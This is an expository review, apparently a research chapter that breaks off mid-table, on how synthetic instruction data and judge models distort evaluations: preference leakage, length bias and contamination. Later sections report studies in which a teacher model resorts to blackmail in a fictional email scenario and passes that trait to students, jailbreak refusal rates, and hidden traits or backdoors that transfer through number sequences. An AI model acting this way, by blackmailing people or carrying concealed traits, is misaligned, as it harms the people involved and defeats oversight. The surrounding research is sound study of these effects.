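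The evidence for Magpie's lead over the older datasets comes mainly from students built from Llama 3 8B. *Magpie* also trained Qwen students, but compared them only with Alibaba's official chat models. Training Gemma and Qwen base models on all of these datasets would show whether the ranking holds for students unrelated to the Llama teachers.

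## How imitated style and related judges inflate scores

A student model picks up its teacher's style more readily than its knowledge, and a rater comparing two answers may reward that style. By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models matched ChatGPT in more than style.

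### The 2023 imitation study

The training data consisted of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's first LLaMA models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on as many as 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

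On tests with fixed answers, the students did no better than their base models. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The drop after training on broad conversations doesn't necessarily mean the students lost knowledge. The test accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, so a student that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose marks for facts it knows. But scores on MMLU and on HumanEval's coding problems didn't improve either. Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

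The students' style, meanwhile, became very close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also wrote a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so again 83% of the time when it answered a second time. In one example, a student explained a reinforcement-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

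The same split appears with newer models and a language model as judge. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, had GPT-4 Turbo write the endings of 80,000 web texts and trained Mistral 7B on them, with no instructions in the data. Mistral 7B's score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, rose from 3.73 to 7.29, but its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 60.97 to 62.00. Training on the original web texts improved neither score noticeably.

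Later work on reasoning limits how far the 2023 conclusion applies. Yang, Lai and colleagues found that students' accuracy in maths depended heavily on which teacher wrote their training solutions. Style alone does not produce correct final answers, so the students must have learned more from some teachers than from others. Magpie's supplementary reasoning tasks also greatly improved a student's GSM8K score.

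These results fit the last row of the table, where data aimed at one kind of task did help. Written-out solutions also show a student the steps, unlike short factual answers. The newer students also started from much better base models, so fine-tuning may partly bring out abilities they already had. For broad chat data, which makes up most of Magpie, the 2023 result still holds up well.

### Preference leakage

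When a language model replaces the crowdworkers as judge, it may be related to the teacher whose style the student has copied. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting inflation of scores "preference leakage" in their paper *Preference Leakage*. They distinguish three relationships between teacher and judge: the two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (through fine-tuning or training on its outputs), or both can belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

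For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, using the base versions to avoid influence from other chat models. The three teachers then judged the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, comparing them with each other rather than with a fixed GPT-4 reference.

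The preference leakage score for teachers i and j is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) ]

where WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives to teacher i's student, and AVG(i,j) is the average of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). The score is high if each judge rates its own student well above the average of the two judges. Here is a calculation with invented win rates.

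| | Student of A | Student of B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate from judge A | 60% | 40% |
| Win rate from judge B | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Excess from the student's own teacher | 7.5 / 52.5 = 14.3% | 7.5 / 47.5 = 15.8% |

The score is the average of the two excesses, 15.0%. When there are no ties, the formula reduces to d / (4m(1 − m)), where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and m is their average. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap, here 15 points. If one student's average win rate is 90%, the same gap gives a score 2.8 times as high, so scores are comparable only between pairs of students that are similarly well matched.

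This design handles differences in quality well, because both judges compare the same answers and a better student should do better with both. Differences in the judges' accuracy are harder to rule out. A judge that votes at random gives every student 50%, so its disagreement with a more accurate judge could look like bias. But in one result that Li and colleagues report in full, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student on AlpacaEval 2, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it, so they cannot explain why the two judges chose different winners.

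The table shows the leakage scores, including those for three pairs that the researchers added later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, average | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
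| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 10.4% | 13.0% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | −3.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Repeating the original Mistral evaluations three times changed the scores little. Rewording the judges' instructions changed them more, raising the Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from −1.5% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and Llama. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

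### Why one pair shows almost no leakage

Similar writing by their students may explain part, but not all, of why GPT-4o and Llama show no leakage, since it would leave the judges no familiar style to favour. The two students evidently do differ in some way. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from, and it was right 82.4% of the time. Even if it identified every answer from Gemini's student, it must have been right about 74% of the time on the other two, assuming equal numbers of answers from each.

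Even if Gemini is the most biased judge, the amount of leakage must depend on the pair of judges as well as on the individual judges. Three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority votes, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. If each score were the sum of the two judges' separate biases, the first three Mistral averages would give Gemini a bias of about 20 points, GPT-4o 4 and Llama −4. Gemini's score with Claude would then be about 16 points higher than GPT-4o's score with Claude, but it is only 1.4 points higher.

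A third explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. If both judges favor the same features, they give the same verdicts and the leakage score is zero, even if people would disagree with both. A low score therefore shows that the two judges agree, but not that either is fair. A larger human comparison of this pair's students would help decide between these explanations.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

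The researchers used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini for most of their further experiments. The score fell as the teacher and judge became less closely related.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

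In the inheritance tests, the students of GPT-4o and Gemini generated the training data for new Mistral students. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured these second-generation students almost as strongly as the students they had taught directly. A dataset may therefore carry a judge's style even if its documentation names an apparently unrelated teacher. The family tests used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges from the same series as the teachers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges from older series.

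Diluting the data weakens the effect, with no clear cut-off. Li and colleagues replaced part of each teacher's 30,000 examples with human writing or responses from other models, leaving between 10% and 70% of the original data. The leakage score rose with the share of original data.

They also report more leakage with smaller students and suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur constantly, such as format. But the pattern is inconsistent across model families. Among Llama 3 students, the average leakage score falls from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, while among Qwen2.5 students the 3-billion model has the highest score, 35.4%, compared with 31.1% for the 0.5-billion model. These differences are small, given that prompt wording can move a score by ten points.

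The training method seems to matter more. Supervised fine-tuning gave 23.6%, DPO gave 5.2%, and putting four examples in the model's prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%. But the teachers had different roles in these tests. For DPO, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, and the teachers only chose between two responses at a time. The low score may mean that a teacher's choices carry less of its style than its text does. It doesn't show that DPO would remove a style the student had already learned in supervised fine-tuning, which is how the Magpie students learned theirs.

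Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming questions, where more than one answer can be good. This is what one would expect if judges rely on style when correctness doesn't decide between answers.

The judges' bias toward their students did not depend on recognising the students' answers. When asked whether their own student had written an answer, or which of two answers it had written, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. To find out which features of the answers affect the judgments, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers before judging.

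| Change to the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that style and format contribute to leakage and that wording contributes little. The results for Llama and Gemini fit this conclusion, but changing the wording removed over a third of the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini. The same Qwen model also produced all the rewritten answers, which makes them more alike regardless of which feature it was told to remove. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surface features contribute to leakage, but it doesn't show as clearly which ones do.

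### Attempts to correct the judge

To test remedies, Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly picks the student minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects it. For example, if GPT-4 picks the student in 30% of the comparisons that people awarded to the other model, and rejects it in 12% of those that people awarded to the student, the error bias is 18.

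| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Corrections estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy, contextual calibration, made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of comparisons, so it doesn't help someone who used a language model because they had no such data. The measure also lacks a control. GPT-4 might overrate Vicuna's answers because they are long or neatly laid out, and an unrelated judge might do the same.

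A more direct remedy is to choose a judge from outside the teacher's family. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this but acknowledges that models from different companies probably share much of their pre-training data. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges from several families and reports that the mix of families matters more than the number of judges. A different company's model may still have learned from the teacher's outputs, so the inheritance result is a reason for caution here too.

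Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than in human voting. GPT-4 Turbo itself ranked one place higher. With so few models, such small shifts could have many causes.

### Do judges really favour their own kind?

Earlier claims about biased judges now look too strong. In a typical test, a model judges its own wrong answer against a correct one, and any vote for its own answer counts as self-preference. But a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to judge the solutions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) added a control in which the judge saw another model's wrong answer instead of its own. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

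The remaining self-preference varies by judge. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 points more often than it chose another model's inferior answer. For Gemma-2-9b, the difference was 22.9 points. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this difference in some cases and increased it in others, so the small benefit of reasoning in Li and colleagues' test may not carry over to other judges.

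This criticism applies less to preference leakage, because the leakage score already compares two judges on the same answers. It does apply to the claim that a judge is biased whenever it prefers its own student, since the judge may prefer the student because its answers are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test of related judges in *Who Judges Matters*. They had Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models judge answers from all four families to 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders. They then measured how much more support a family's answers received from its own judge than from the other three.

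| Family | Simple comparison within one judge | Corrected comparison across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Yi | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | – | 8.4 points |
| Llama | – | 3.4 points |

Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families makes Qwen look very biased and Yi fair, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. After the correction, all four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 points on average. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality did not reduce the effect. Llama showed the least bias, as it did in Li and colleagues' human comparison, although these were different Llama models.

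Awuni and colleagues also found a likely reason. On average, judges assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The same mechanism could produce preference leakage, since supervised fine-tuning teaches a student to write text its teacher finds probable. Awuni and colleagues did not test students trained on another model's outputs, however, so their results support the preference leakage finding but don't replicate it.

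Their judges were also unreliable. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of the comparisons. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides some family preference, so the true preference could be larger than 6.7 points.

An earlier check by Dubois and colleagues is more reassuring about rankings. They ranked five chat models on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and report the same order from every judge. Claude and Mistral both placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. But those five models differed greatly in ability. When models trained on two datasets score only a few points apart, a judge's preference for related models could much more easily decide the order.

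### What length control leaves in

A judge can prefer long answers even if it is unrelated to the teacher. This preference isn't always a mistake, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to this extra information.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates the effect of padding from that of content. Five judges compared answers with expanded versions that were almost three times as long but no better. The scores below are the share of votes for one version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

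| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

Length bias therefore depends on the judge. All five judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they could also recognise when length was worthwhile. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type, over plain text with the same content. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

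A student that learns to break every answer into headed lists keeps any advantage this gives under the length-controlled win rate, except for the part that varies with length. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists, but the standard benchmark leaves them out.

The correction for length is also incomplete. It worked well when Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, but its effect on other models varied.

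| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | LC win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

The correction removed almost all of the difference for Mixtral. Most of the range in points remained for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved if the concise answers left out something useful.

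The regression itself suggests another limit. Its length term is a coefficient multiplied by

tanh((student's length − reference's length) / standard deviation of this difference)

where tanh flattens out towards 1 for large positive values. Suppose a student's answers are on average 1,000 characters longer than the reference answers, with a standard deviation of 400. For differences from 600 to 1,400 characters, the tanh value only rises from 0.91 to 1.00. It is then almost constant, and the regression can hardly distinguish "this model writes long answers" from "this model is better".

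In such cases, the regression tends to attribute the result to the model. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length coefficient because people could otherwise cheat by cutting their worst answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the poor results to shortness and predict much better ones at full length. A GPT-4 model whose answers were cut this way had a plain win rate of 3.7%, but its LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

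### Magpie's filters and PiKa's judge

Most of the ready-made filters for Magpie-Pro select for longer responses, which judges often reward. Compared with unfiltered data, the filter behind the main Magpie-Pro results raised the student's plain win rate by 7.3 points but its length-controlled (LC) win rate by only 3.4, so about half of the gain disappears with length control. The rest may reflect better answers, since the filter also removes low-quality pairs, but some of it could come from layout, because long responses have more room for headings and lists.

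Preference leakage is a poor explanation for Magpie's lead over older datasets. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, so favouritism towards its own family would have helped WildChat and ShareGPT, whose responses came from OpenAI models. If GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge in the comparison of seven teachers, as it usually was, favouritism would have helped GPT-4, which came last. A direct relation to the judge also doesn't explain the large differences Feuer and Hegde found between generators, since their judge was GPT-4o-mini and none of the six generators came from OpenAI.

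PiKa is more exposed to this bias because GPT-4o is both its teacher and its main judge, the closest of the three relations. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama suggests the bias adds little to PiKa's lead over Magpie-Pro, whose responses come from a Llama model. But the two models may share preferences, and the other judges that confirmed the lead also came from OpenAI. A Gemini judge would be a more demanding test, since Gemini disagreed most with GPT-4o about their students. Newer Gemini models also rated the two datasets closer in quality than GPT-4o did.

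## Benchmark answers, refusals and hidden traits that students inherit

A test with fixed answers needs no judge, so a student gains little on it by copying its teacher's style. But the teacher may have been trained on the test questions, and its outputs can pass information about the answers to the student. Researchers comparing training methods would then credit the method with points that came from the leak. Safety comparisons have a similar problem, because a student can inherit its teacher's refusals, and sometimes preferences that the training text never mentions.

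### Test answers passed on by a teacher

Contamination means training on a benchmark's test questions. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately created an extreme case. They trained teacher models on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, or of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The teachers then scored over 92%. They then trained new students on different questions, from the medical exam collection MedMCQA or the reading test RACE. As in Lu and Liu's experiments, a weight α set how much of the loss came from matching the teacher, which here meant matching its scores for the answer options. The rest came from the correct medical or reading answers. In the main runs with BERT and GPT-2, two small older language models, α was 1, so the students learned only from the teacher's scores.

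Guessing gives about 25% on both tests, and BERT and GPT-2 students trained without a contaminated teacher scored 25 to 27%. The table shows the accuracy of students trained with a contaminated teacher.

| Student | Teacher | GPQA, via MedMCQA | GPQA, via RACE | MMLU-Redux, via MedMCQA | MMLU-Redux, via RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9 | 69.2 | 62.3 | 47.1 |
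| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.0 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3 | 41.1 | 39.1 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4 | 35.4 | 47.5 | 44.3 |

On GPQA, the best student came close to the 77.3% scored by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. The Llama result is weaker evidence because Llama models can answer some of these questions without a leak, and the researchers give no score for a Llama student with a clean teacher.

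The leak was hard to stop. With only 500 medical questions, the two-layer BERT student still scored 49.0% on GPQA. It scored 48.5% when the teacher's scores made up only a tenth of the loss. When each student taught the next for five generations, the last one scored 72.2%. The student scored 50.0% even when the researchers replaced all the answer options in the medical questions with identical strings of the letter "a". It can't have learned useful science from those questions, but it seems to have learned how the teacher's network responds to questions in general, and picked up the memorised test answers as a result.

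These numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. The teachers had trained intensively on one test, whereas an ordinary teacher's training data perhaps includes some test questions among trillions of tokens. All the tests were multiple choice. The students also learned from numerical scores, which carry far more information than the text a Magpie student trains on, so contamination through text needs separate evidence.

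### Test questions in synthetic text

The simplest kind of leak occurs when the teacher writes out a test question it has memorised, just as models sampled with an empty user turn sometimes repeat their training questions. Exact copies are rare. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a synthetic science corpus of 159.6 million documents, 17 of which contained test material because the generating model had repeated GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word. An older synthetic corpus, Cosmopedia-v2, had 313 such documents among 39.1 million.

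Other scans also find low rates of benchmark overlap. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used language models to rewrite web pages and flagged every document that shared a run of ten tokens with a benchmark. In the worst case, it flagged 0.057% of the documents. The highest rate in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, was 0.026%, in the reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning.

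All three scans look for identical wording. K2-Horizon's developers acknowledge that their scan misses paraphrased or translated questions, which are the kind a language model is most likely to produce. When Barbero and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data, string matching also missed most of the near-copies.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) searched its post-training data for copies, paraphrases and translations of benchmark questions. It removed 20,671 examples, only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The 6.0% matters more for a score. If a model would otherwise get half of the leaked questions wrong, and the leak corrects them all, its score rises by three points. Some gaps between datasets are smaller than that. The data came from public collections as well as from models, so teachers are responsible for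 only part of the leak.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern in the training data of the Olmo models. Training examples that restate a test question are rare, yet most of the test questions examined had at least one. Standard decontamination methods removed few of these examples. The researchers checked only the 100 closest training examples for each question, so they probably missed some.

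Contamination also has no clear boundary. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) sets up four increasingly subtle cases: exact copies, paraphrases, problems of a similar type, and answers that follow a benchmark's style of reasoning. Few people would object to training a student on the types of problem in a benchmark, but a lot of such training can still make one dataset look better than another for reasons unrelated to how its makers produced it.

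None of the eight metrics for filtering Magpie data compares instructions with benchmark questions. Contamination still probably does not explain Magpie's main lead, which appears only on the judged benchmarks. It is more likely to have contributed to the large GSM8K gain from the supplementary reasoning tasks, because the teacher may have seen GSM8K problems during training and repeated some when writing maths questions. Searching the supplement for paraphrases of GSM8K test questions would show whether any had leaked.

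### What happened to the refusals

Xu and colleagues also used TrustLLM, a collection of tests of safety, fairness, ethics, privacy and robustness. They compared Meta's official 8B model with a student trained on the 300,000 filtered Magpie-Pro pairs. The table shows some of the results. Higher is better except in the third row.

| Test | Official Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Magpie-Pro student |
|---|---|---|
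| Refuses jailbreak prompts | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Refuses requests for misuse | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Refuses harmless prompts | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Recognises stereotypes | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Judges everyday social behaviour | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| ETHICS (moral judgments) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Refuses to leak private information | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Withstands adversarial wording | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The student failed to refuse 20% of these prompts, compared with 7% for the official model. But it refused harmless prompts almost as often as the official model and protected private information better, so it had not simply become less cautious.

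Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the student is slightly worse on safety and fairness, but say it is better on ethics, privacy and robustness. The claim about ethics is doubtful, because the student did much worse at judging everyday social behaviour and the other ethics scores differed by no more than 0.04.

The student's teacher was the 70B version, not the official 8B model, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often the 70B version refuses the same prompts. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the teacher's caution the student failed to learn. The official 8B model had also been through preference training, unlike the student.

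The training data contain very few harmful requests. A safety classifier flagged 0.049% of the full Magpie-Pro dataset for non-violent crime and 0.001% for violent crime. At those rates, 300,000 pairs would include about 150 examples involving non-violent crime and three involving violent crime. The filter probably removed some refusals too. Xu and colleagues note that a minimum reward can screen out refusals, and this filter also kept the longest responses, while refusals tend to be short.

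The student's 80% refusal rate on the jailbreak prompts is therefore surprising. A small number of refusals may be enough to teach the student to refuse. The base model may already have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in its pre-training data, or the student may have learned caution from the teacher's ordinary answers. The comparison includes neither the base model nor a student trained on another dataset, so it cannot separate these explanations.

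An experiment on political censorship gives some evidence that students can inherit hidden traits from a teacher. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 ordinary prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, then trained the Llama 3.2 3B base model on the answers. The teacher often repeats the Chinese government's position on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Only four of the 20,000 examples touched on such subjects, and Conmy removed them before training. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of test questions, compared with about 44% for the teacher and 1% for the base model before this training.

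Conmy then added 660 questions about China to the 20,000 prompts. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when the Qwen model answered them, and fell to about 5% when a Gemma model answered them honestly. So the trait spread through unrelated data, but a few hundred examples on the subject had more influence than all the others. If refusals behave the same way, a filter that discards a few hundred of them could make a student much less safe without changing its other scores. Conmy did not test that, and adds that other political content in the data may have caused part of the effect.

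In another of Conmy's tests, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which almost always resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario where it handles a company's email and discovers an employee's affair. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's ordinary answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-playing prompts from the data made no difference, but having another model answer them cut the rate to 8.7%. A student built on a Qwen base model picked up almost no blackmail from the same teacher, so a trait that passes to one student may not pass to another.

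### Traits hidden in numbers

Ordinary answers can contain faint clues to a teacher's opinions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues removed nearly all possibility of such clues by having the teacher write only numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. A system prompt told the teacher that it loved cats. The teacher then continued short sequences such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711", and the researchers discarded any output containing anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences, without the system prompt, and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite animal.

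After training on 25,800 sequences, one student answered "cat" 87% of the time. It was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank limits how complex the addition can be, and here it was 1, the lowest possible. A student trained by updating all its weights answered "cat" only 3% of the time.

The standard control is a student trained on numbers from the same model without the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* to look for the cause inside the model. They measured how the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, while training on the control numbers hardly did. When they undid the shift along the direction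 the student had learned, over half of the trait disappeared.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen when teacher and student share a starting model. A simplified version, for a squared-error loss, gives the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that produced the trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about J·d, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one training step towards those outputs changes its weights by

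s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The product of the two changes shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

s · d = η ‖J d‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had different starting weights, its J would also be different, so the product would no longer be a square and could have either sign. The argument covers only small changes and gives the direction of the movement but not its size.

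The same effect may partly explain the results in Data Laundering. Its two-layer BERT student scored 73.9% on GPQA with a two-layer teacher, which presumably started from the same pre-trained weights, and 59.4% with a 12-layer teacher. But the training settings also differed between those runs.

### How much depends on a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small base model, that differed in their starting weights or in the order of their pre-training data. They counted the students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

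| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Hidden traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share a starting point, but far more weakly. Even when two models begin pre-training with the same weights, training them on the same text in a different order removes most of the effect.

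Whether a student inherits a trait also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer when they updated all the weights, and little at very low or very high LoRA ranks. Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. They also got strong transfer when they updated all the weights using 500,000 sequences, so the effect is not limited to LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt but 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A test that uses a different system prompt from training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

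Students do not inherit every trait this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports clear transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students inherited capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

### Ordinary instruction data

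The main Magpie-Air student meets the condition of a shared starting model because its teacher is the aligned version of the same base model. The Magpie-Pro students don't meet it because their teacher is a 70B model. Magpie-Air could therefore pass on traits of the official model that no filter would find in the text. But the theorem covers only a small change in weights, and Meta's extensive alignment training probably moved the official model much further than that from the base model.

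The closest experiment with ordinary instructions is phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also tested. A system prompt makes the teacher favour, for example, the United Kingdom, and the teacher then answers instructions from Alpaca. Rules and a language model are used to remove every answer that seems to hint at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, again more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. However, the transfer also works between unrelated models, and later studies found subtle traces of the preference in the text, so a shared starting model is not the main cause. Conmy chose teachers and students from different families to rule out most subliminal learning.

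Tang and colleagues trained base models on the outputs of their own fine-tuned versions, as in Magpie-Air, but their students learned from number sequences or from the teacher's probabilities on web-style text. None of these studies trained a base model on ordinary instruction data from its own aligned version and checked for hidden traits. The Magpie-Air student scored better when trained on Llama's answers than on Qwen's. This could be partly a subliminal effect, but familiar wording could explain it equally well.

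## How to separate a method's effect from its teacher's

A student's score can reflect its teacher's style, knowledge, leaked test answers and hidden traits, as well as the method that produced its training data. Comparing two datasets therefore tests the methods behind them only if the same teacher wrote the responses in both. A crossed design meets this condition by having every teacher answer every set of instructions and training a separate student on each combination.

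### The crossed design

Two sets of instructions and two generators give four students. The score of the student trained on instruction set i with responses from generator j is

S_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij

where μ is the average of all four scores, a_i is the amount by which instruction set i raises or lowers that average, and b_j is the same for generator j. The terms a and b are the main effects. The interaction, c_ij, is what remains when a set of instructions suits one generator better than the other.

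Here is an example with invented scores.

| | Older generator | Newer generator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written instructions | 12 | 26 | 19 |
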